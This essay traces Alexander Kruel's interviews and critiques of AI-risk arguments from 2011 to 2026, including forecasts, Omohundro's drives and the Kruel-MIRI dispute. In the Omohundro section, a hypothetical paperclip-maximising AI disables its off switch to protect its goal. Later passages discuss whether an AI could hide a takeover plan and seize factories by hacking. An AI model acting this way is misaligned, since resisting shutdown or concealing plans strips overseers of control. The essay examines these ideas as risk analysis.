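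Nilsson's figures puzzled readers for another reason. He gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2100 and a 90% chance that it would become superhuman within five years, yet only a 0.01% chance of extinction this century. Suppose that the 0.01% is the overall risk, and that all of it comes from AI that improves this fast. Then

P(extinction | fast superhuman AI) = 0.0001 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.00012.

That is 0.012%, or about one chance in 8,000. One reader defended the 0.01% as a reasonable estimate for an intelligence explosion, but Nilsson thought that rapid improvement was very likely and that it was unlikely to kill everyone.

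Kruel's formula, however, was for the chance of extinction *given* badly done AI. If Nilsson answered that question, the AI already exists, so the first 0.9 drops out and leaves 0.0001 ÷ 0.9, or 0.011%. This is almost the same number, but it has a different meaning. As an overall risk, 0.01% could reflect confidence in safety work, which Nilsson wanted to begin at once and expand as human-level AI came closer. For example, if he gave badly done AI only a 1% chance of ever being built, the danger from such an AI would be 0.0001 ÷ 0.01, or 1%. If he was giving the conditional risk, confidence in safety work can't explain the low number, because badly done AI by definition has no safety proof. Nilsson must then have thought even an unproven superhuman AI almost harmless. This may be partly because "superhuman" for him meant superhuman at jobs, and another reader noted that a machine built to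 fill orders for paperclips has no reason to maximise the number of paperclips.

### Legg's forecast since 2011

Legg has kept to 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he had not changed his mind since first making the prediction more than two decades earlier, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. On his blog on 31 December 2011, he gave his estimate as a skewed bell curve (a log-normal distribution) with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. That curve reaches 90% in the second half of the 2030s, well before the 2050 he had given Kruel, so his 90% year varied more than his central estimate.

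The same post predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) within eight years. This would be one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of them learned. By the end of 2019, separate systems could do each of these things. Commenters later pointed to Gato, a single DeepMind model from 2022 that played games, captioned images and controlled a robot arm, as a near match about three years late.

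The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that by December 2025 Legg was distinguishing two levels of AGI. "Minimal" AGI can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years later. His 2011 forecast therefore still holds for minimal AGI, but his estimate for full AGI falls in the early 2030s.

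He doubted early safety work, but he has since co-written a Google DeepMind paper (Bridgers, Ijitoye and colleagues, 2025) that develops an approach to AGI risks grave enough to "significantly harm humanity". In 2011 he predicted that such research would stay on the fringe until people took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within their lifetimes. Google DeepMind now takes it seriously. The company says AGI is close and has set up an institute to consider what follows, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

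### Milestones and capabilities in December 2026

Kruel also asked what milestone would show that human-level AI was at most five years away. Hector Levesque, who would not guess a year, named the reading comprehension of a 10-year-old. Language models had reached that by 2023 at the latest, when OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on university entrance exams, so Levesque's five years end by 2028. Legg said the field would be "getting close" when a machine could learn a wide range of games from raw perception and apply what it learned in one game to another. Gato played many games with one network, but it is less clear how much it applied what it learned in one game to others.

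A commenter under the Schmidhuber interview, whom Kruel recognised as someone on his mailing list, gave a milestone that failed. It was a program not explicitly designed for chess that beats a chess master. DeepMind's AlphaZero arguably qualified in 2017, and its successor MuZero, which did not start with the rules, in 2019. The five years were up by 2024 at the latest. The same commenter thought a program that could generate convincing images of Manhattan streets "impossibly distant", which image generators now do routinely. His dates were 2050, 2150 and 2300, on the theory that human-level AI needed three to seven more fundamental innovations at one every 25 years. (Counted from 2011, that gives 2086 to 2186, so even the arithmetic was loose.)

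AI capabilities in 2026 support the forecasts of early dates, especially under Kruel's later definition, which names four skills. In mathematics, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in September. *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, in Live Science, reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, though credit for the method is disputed. The number of agents is half of Hall's 20,000 copies, and the problem they worked on needs no laboratory. In software, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by the evaluator METR in November, reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

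AI research is further along than Hayes expected when he put the chance of self-improvement at zero and said nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, so this is closer to Legg's picture of a team scaling up its system than to a machine rewriting itself overnight.

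Nilsson's test is harder to pass. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects can all be done at a computer, whereas Nilsson's test covers 80% of all jobs.

### What a missed year means

Whether human-level AI has arrived depends on which of these definitions one uses. If it has not, the years by which Demski, Legg, Wang and Hall gave it a 10% chance have passed without it, as has the median such year, 2025. That is only weak evidence against their estimates. Legg, for example, gave a 10% chance by 2018, and so a 90% chance that it would not arrive by then. His figures imply that once 2018 had passed without it, the chance of arrival by 2028 was (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or 44%, down from 50%.

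The same reasoning can be used to compare forecasters. Someone who had been certain that nothing would happen before 2018 becomes more credible relative to Legg by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. The factor is 2 when a 50% year passes and 10 when a 90% year passes. The first 50% years in the table are Demski's 2027 and Legg's 2028, and no 90% year comes before Hall's 2040. The number of forecasters doesn't add much either, because all 20 were predicting the same event, so its absence by 2025 counts as a single observation.

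Experts still disagree about as widely as Kruel's respondents did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record) said 2047. Those dates are later than the 2035 given by Kruel's respondents, but the survey set a much higher standard for AI, and the panel answered in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes result.

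The extinction estimates have had no comparable test. Nobody in the table except Hayes ruled extinction out, but all of the numerical estimates except Legg's were at or below 1%, so nearly everyone who answered would have expected humanity to survive to 2026. Some of the reasons given for low estimates have held up less well. Developers have gone beyond the unworldly boffin Hayes described, and now sell agents that work towards a goal for hours and take actions along the way. Plaisted's reason was that people would be worried enough to take safeguards, and the worry, at least, is now widespread.

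## Kruel's later critiques and the replies, 2011 to the present

Kruel set out his own doubts in comments under the interviews and in a series of LessWrong posts. The fullest post was *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, written in March 2012 in reply to a forum user who had asked for a compact version of the argument that a fast take-off makes AI dangerous. It lists nine conditions that he thought must all hold for the Singularity Institute to be the best choice for a donor who wants to do as much good as possible.

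### Nine conditions

| Condition | Kruel's doubt | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fast self-improvement is logically possible | Extra computing power may bring steeply diminishing returns, and an AI may be unable to prove that a change preserves its goals | A few improvements, or a lot of spare hardware, could give an AI a decisive lead even if progress then stalls |
| 2. It is physically possible | Theories of general intelligence are too abstract to settle this | Condition 3 already includes it |
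| 3. It is economically feasible | Antimatter bombs are possible too, but the antimatter for one would take 2 billion years to make | An AI would start inside a civilisation that already has factories and computers |
| 4. It is the default outcome of building general AI | Designers that capable would hardly forget to limit the AI's time, space and energy | Something can happen without being the default |
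| 5. General AI arrives quickly | Slow development would let people learn from small mistakes | A take-off could be sudden even if it came after a thousand years of slow work |
| 6. The Institute can solve friendly AI | Nobody knows how to start getting an AI to recognise humans as distinct beings | A donation only has to raise the chance that somebody solves it |
| 7. The Institute does not increase the risk | Its research could help others build AI, and its findings could leak | Only the net effect matters |
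| 8. It does not bring about something worse than extinction | An almost friendly AI could make life hell for everyone | As for condition 7, though one reader shared the worry |
| 9. It makes sense to support the Institute now | Later tools may do the same research far more efficiently | This is the conclusion, so it can't also be a premise |

Kruel wrote the chance of an intelligence explosion as the chance that the first five conditions hold together:

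P(explosion) = P(1 ∧ 2 ∧ 3 ∧ 4 ∧ 5).

Kruel gave no numbers. As with the multiplication objection of 2010, readers may be tempted to multiply separate estimates for the formula's conditions, and gwern pointed out that some of the conditions contain others. Whatever is economically feasible is also physically and logically possible. If a reader gives logical possibility 80%, physical possibility 60% and economic feasibility 40%, the chance that all three hold is 40%, because the first two always hold when the third does. Multiplying the three estimates gives 19%. Gwern added that this method can shrink any probability. Multiplying two claims rated at 99% each gives 98%, but splitting each claim into three parts and rating each part at 99% lowers the result to 94%. Kruel answered that he had not meant to count anything twice and that, to the extent he had, he was "simply wrong".

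Removing the overlaps and the conditions that aren't necessary from Kruel's list of nine leaves two questions, whether fast self-improvement is feasible and whether the Institute's work does more good than harm. A commenter suggested adding the condition that no other charity does more good per extra dollar. Kruel's conclusion about donors depends on that condition more than on most of the nine.

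Kruel made a start on comparing causes by imagining a 60% chance that AI wipes people out and a 10% chance that something else does if AI doesn't. He argued that if work on friendly AI is less than a sixth as likely to succeed as work on the other danger, donors should fund the latter. He was right to weigh the chances of success, but a sixth is the wrong threshold. On his figures, humanity's chance of survival is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. Removing the other danger raises that to 40%, because the 60% risk from AI remains, while removing the danger from AI raises it to 90%. The gains are 4 and 54 percentage points, so friendly AI remains the better cause unless work on the other danger is more than 13.5 times as likely to succeed.

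He also argued that an AI could not hide a plan to take over. He reasoned that to keep its goals intact, it must be able to predict how improved versions of itself will behave, and its makers could use the same methods to predict the AI. Gwern replied that people can't predict the next move of their own chess programs, and that programmers hold a contest for code whose harmful behaviour a careful reader will miss. Kruel said he meant large plans, which require a lot of visible action. Gwern agreed that people would notice those, but perhaps too late to stop them. Kruel's argument works only if the makers understand the AI's methods as well as the AI does, which becomes less likely as the AI gets further ahead of them.

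One reader thought the post set a new standard for scepticism about the Institute, while another called it "a pile of false analogies". Yvain, the LessWrong name of the blogger Scott Alexander, asked whether Kruel had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's collected posts. Kruel, who by one count had published 82 posts of his own in a year and a half, thought he had read about 30 of the several hundred. Yvain said the Sequences had changed his mind on this question. But when Kruel asked which posts had done it, Yvain looked through the list and was surprised to find none that made the case directly.

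Kruel mentioned in the same thread that he had by then written to more than 400 AI researchers and computer scientists. Fewer than one in ten of them, 36 in all, answered under their own names.

### Is Omohundro's argument circular?

Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* starts from an agent that has a goal, predicts the results of its actions and chooses the action that serves the goal best on average. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged, reasons better and has more resources, so Omohundro expects most agents to pursue all four.

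For example, suppose an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and it will make 1,000 if it keeps running. If there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off before it has made any, its expected output is 900. If disabling the switch removes that risk but reduces its output by 20 paperclips, its expected output is 980, so it disables the switch even though its goal doesn't mention survival.

In comments under the third round of interviews, Kruel called the paper tautological. He said that anyone who assumes an agent that improves itself explosively and takes every goal to its logical extreme has already assumed the danger. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* he added that the goal "maximise paperclips" does not specify how fast or how economically to make them, so an AI could wait for paperclips to form by chance, or value them only until someone turns it off. He wrote that an AI won't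 protect itself unless its makers program it to.

The charge of circularity fails because the AI in the paperclip example disables the switch even though the example includes no self-improvement and no wish to survive. An AI that maximises paperclips also wouldn't wait for them to form by chance, since it can expect more paperclips if it makes them.

Kruel's point about being turned off is better. Suppose the designers credit the AI with 1,000 paperclips whenever someone switches it off. The AI then expects 980 paperclips if it disables the switch and 1,000 if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch alone. The drive to survive therefore depends on the details of the goal, and careful designers could remove it. But somebody has to get those details right for a much more capable AI, and the Institute wanted to fund research on how to do that.

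A commenter thought designers would prefer such agents if they could have them, probably with the goal of maximising a company's profits. Kruel replied that most researchers wanted tools that help people, such as data-mining software. He agreed that an agent of Omohundro's kind is the ideal in general AI, but he expected it only after a long series of earlier designs, with no sudden leaps. By then the two sides still disagreed about when and how abruptly such agents would arrive, but no longer about whether Omohundro's conclusion follows.

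Kruel later gave another reason for calm when a commenter objected that nobody had a theory of ethics good enough to program into an AI. He replied that software keeps getting better at doing what its users mean, and that he saw no reason why this should suddenly reverse. Elsewhere in the thread, another commenter argued that an AI built to make paperclips could understand people as well as it needed to and still not care about them. The trend Kruel described is real, but users can correct ordinary software after it goes wrong, whereas the Institute was worried about an AI that would not let them correct it.

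### What intelligence can do by itself

Kruel also doubted that a machine could achieve much by thinking alone. He asked readers to imagine 100 leading scientists and military strategists sent back to ancient Rome with machine guns. They would know far more than the Romans, but would soon run out of ammunition and could not build the industry needed to make more. He thought an AI in today's world would be in the same position.

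Commenters brought up the roughly 530 Spaniards who set out against the Aztecs. Kruel replied that the Spaniards had local allies and that the rest of the region held out for more than a century. Gwern's stronger answer was that the time travellers fail because Rome has no modern factories, whereas an AI would begin in a world full of them. Kruel asked how the AI would gain control of them. Gwern said people had proposed dozens of ways, starting with hacking computers, and that a critic can always find fault with a plan nobody has carried out. Another commenter, Bugmaster, sided with Kruel. He was willing to call such plans possible but asked whether they were likely.

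Kruel fully conceded that an AI with advanced nanotechnology, machines that assemble things atom by atom, could take over the world. The dispute was therefore about how quickly an AI could get such technology. A commenter suggested that a fast enough mind could plan for thousands of years of its own time before people reacted. Others answered, much as rwallace had in 2010, that building things takes just as long however fast the planner thinks. This limit is the strongest part of Kruel's case. It makes a takeover within hours less plausible, but it does little to rule out a slower one by an AI that can wait.

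His argument about creativity was weaker. He said that discoveries come from many people following different interests, often with no practical use in mind. Benoît Mandelbrot, for example, did not study fractals to help film-makers generate landscapes. Kruel argued that a single AI with one simple goal would lack that variety. But as one reader pointed out, an AI with enough hardware could run a society of AIs. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 were close to that.

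In *The Futility of Intelligence*, Kruel reused the text of Yudkowsky's essay arguing that "emergence" explains nothing, substituting "intelligence" to make the same argument about that word. He proposed two tests, using the sentence "the AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" as an example. The sentence predicts the same thing if "intelligence" is deleted, and it is no less informative if the word is replaced with "magic".

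Yvain disagreed, arguing that an explanation can be useful without describing every muscle or brain cell. "The cheetah won because it is fast" rules out a head start and lazy opponents, just as "General Lee won because he was intelligent" rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons.

In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, Kruel accepted that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power, but said that nobody can use it to estimate how likely an AI is to have an advantage or how large the advantage would be. He compared it to the word "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts, which the writers put wherever the plot needed a solution, leaving consultants to fill in the jargon later. A commenter thought this went too far, arguing that telling someone who has lost their keys that the keys exist is unhelpful but not meaningless, because the keys might have been destroyed.

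A reader of the original post partly supported Kruel, arguing that it is hard to tell whether a general who wins four evenly matched battles is brilliant or lucky, since one in 16 ordinary generals would do the same. Yvain put the chance of brilliance at 93%, assuming that brilliance and luck were initially equally likely. But if only one general in a hundred is brilliant, and brilliant generals always win, the chance after four victories is 14%. Yvain then gave the better example of a dog, which would make a terrible general however much military theory anyone read to it. He saw no reason for greater intelligence to stop helping just above the human level. Kruel had already answered that the gap between chimpanzees and people does not prove that a similar gap exists above people.

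Kruel was right that the word cannot quantify an advantage, but Yvain showed that it can still describe one that is real and sometimes overwhelming. Neither had a way to measure how large an AI's advantage would be.

### Narrow tools in human hands

Kruel thought the greatest danger would come earlier, from "automatic scientists", narrow programs that search for solutions to hard problems in biology and nanotechnology. Once such a program could solve a problem better than people can, hostile people could use it to kill or control large numbers of others without waiting for a general AI. Making the program friendly wouldn't help, because its users would choose its goals. He suggested putting cheap sensors in mobile phones to detect pathogens, poisons and radioactive material early. A reader found the idea of a network that detects every threat "a tad unrealistic".

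The argument is a good reason to worry about misuse, but it changes which danger comes first without removing the later one. Muehlhauser's 2012 case for prioritizing AI risk also applies to it. He thought some people would probably survive an engineered plague or a nuclear war, but that a hostile superintelligence could hunt down the survivors. He also expected a friendly superintelligence to prevent the other catastrophes.

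### Kruel's concessions, and Karnofsky's critique

For most of this period Kruel objected to the Institute's confidence rather than to the idea of AI risk. If it had said that AI might be dangerous and that somebody should evaluate the risk carefully, he would never have criticised it. Under the third round of interviews he called AI risk speculation that people should take seriously, and said it justified having an organisation like the Institute, to which he had donated several times. In March 2012 he wrote that if he could distribute the world's resources, he would give researchers on existential risk their share, including the Institute, but that he would not choose it if he could support only one cause. He described his opinion as "highly volatile" and said he had at moments thought the Institute was the best charity of all.

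In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute with three main objections. He argued that an AI built to maximise a supposedly friendly goal would still be extremely dangerous. He thought the Institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on its own, and a tool, which only calculates and advises. He also objected that the Institute's scenario required many specific things to happen together. Beyond these objections, he found the organisation unimpressive, with unclear arguments and few notable endorsements.

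The last of Karnofsky's three objections is close to Kruel's list, and Kruel had quoted Karnofsky to support his own doubt about the ninth condition. But Karnofsky accepted more of the Institute's case, and wrote that without his three objections he would find it strong enough to invest in. Kruel told him in an email that the case was not strong, and that no mind would ever be able to quickly improve itself and then invent the means to wipe people out. This claim went far beyond anything Kruel had argued in March. Commenters objected that sounding implausible is no evidence against a prediction, and one thought Kruel was wrong to be so sure.

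The Institute answered Karnofsky at length. Yudkowsky wrote a post on tools and agents, arguing that a tool can have hidden dangers too and that making one safe takes the same expertise. Muehlhauser answered the critique point by point. He thanked Karnofsky for writing it clearly, conceded that the Institute's arguments were often vague and its past management poor, and confirmed that two former employees had stolen $118,000. He also restated the case without assuming an intelligence explosion, arguing that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, that research can improve the odds, and that hardly anyone is doing it. This is the best answer to Kruel's first five conditions, since it depends on none of them, but the conditions about the Institute itself still apply.

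Karnofsky's critique was easier to answer than Kruel's. Karnofsky made a few clearly separated objections and said what would change his mind, while Kruel spread his over dozens of hurried posts. Karnofsky could also influence where a lot of donors' money went, which must have helped him get a reply. Still, when Muehlhauser admitted that the arguments were vague, he conceded much of what Kruel had complained about in 2010.

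### The exchange of November 2014

By 2014 much of the dispute had moved to Kruel's own blog, where his criticisms included a page of Yudkowsky quotations. In November he tried to end the dispute with a post titled *Breaking the vicious cycle*. He offered to add counterstatements from MIRI, as the Institute was by then called, to the top of any of his posts, with almost no limits on length or content. He said he had never deliberately lied or misrepresented anyone, but that he had written most of his criticism in a hurry and that it very likely contained misrepresentations.

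Muehlhauser was not sure that MIRI wanted to add such statements. He wished Kruel's criticism were more consistently constructive and called it an uneven mix of "kinda fair criticisms", deliberate straw men and largely irrelevant attacks on character. His example of a straw man was the claim that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is a tautology, which resembles Kruel's charge against Omohundro. That charge was mistaken, but Kruel had given reasons for it and defended it when challenged, so "deliberate" seems unfair. As an attack on character, Muehlhauser cited Kruel's quotations of embarrassing things that Yudkowsky had written at 16. Kruel had told another reader that only two of the quotations were older than 2004, so at most two could have been written at that age.

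Yudkowsky offered Kruel two options. Kruel could add a note to his posts saying that Yudkowsky was decent and honest, that one-sided quotation can make anyone look terrible, and that Kruel regretted it. Yudkowsky would then treat him as if they were starting afresh. Or Kruel could delete his site and stop discussing MIRI and Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky would say nothing about him. If Kruel did neither and his name came up, Yudkowsky would say that Kruel had been carrying on a "one-sided vendetta".

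Kruel apologised for being needlessly offensive and deleted the quotations page. He would not delete the whole site, which also held his photographs and notes on mathematics, but he deleted many more posts and removed the names of MIRI, LessWrong and Yudkowsky from others. He put a slightly altered version of Yudkowsky's note on his "about" page and promised to add nothing negative to future discussions. Muehlhauser thanked him. Yudkowsky had no time to check the changes but accepted them as a possible sign of good faith. He also agreed that only the relevant posts needed a note.

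Readers were divided. One compared the note Yudkowsky wanted to a Stalinist self-criticism. Another said he could forgive someone for calling him a brainwashed cultist only so many times, and that LessWrong had never had a page attacking Kruel. A doctoral student in philosophy reported losing a month or two to finding ways around citing Yudkowsky, after people who had found the quotations online advised against it. One reader thought replacing the names with "AI risk advocates" made the remaining posts more insidious. Kruel answered that he had deleted everything offensive, and that many of the posts still online had never mentioned MIRI. A more sympathetic reader said Kruel had produced much of the least helpful criticism of MIRI, but that reading him had also suggested improvements, such as publishing more, and that LessWrong needed critics.

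The student's complaint is the most concrete evidence of harm on either side. The quotations had made it harder to discuss Yudkowsky's ideas on their merits, as Kruel had been asking people to do since 2010. The settlement also made it harder for later readers to judge how much of Kruel's criticism was fair, because so many of the posts were deleted or edited.

### Axis of Ordinary

Kruel now writes a free newsletter, *Axis of Ordinary*, which the directory Reletter describes as "Links and stuff". It has run for about five years and more than 1,300 issues, and was still appearing about twice a week in May 2026. Much of it is about AI. Recent issues linked to research on using trained models to train better ones, and on a small model that gets record results by directing larger ones. The entries are mostly titles and short extracts, so they show that Kruel follows AI closely but not how dangerous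 he now thinks it is.

The 12 May issue led with Timothy Gowers, whom Kruel had interviewed for his series more than a decade earlier. Gowers had been trying out GPT-5.5 Pro and expected that if AI kept improving at mathematics at anything like its current rate, "we will face a crisis very soon".
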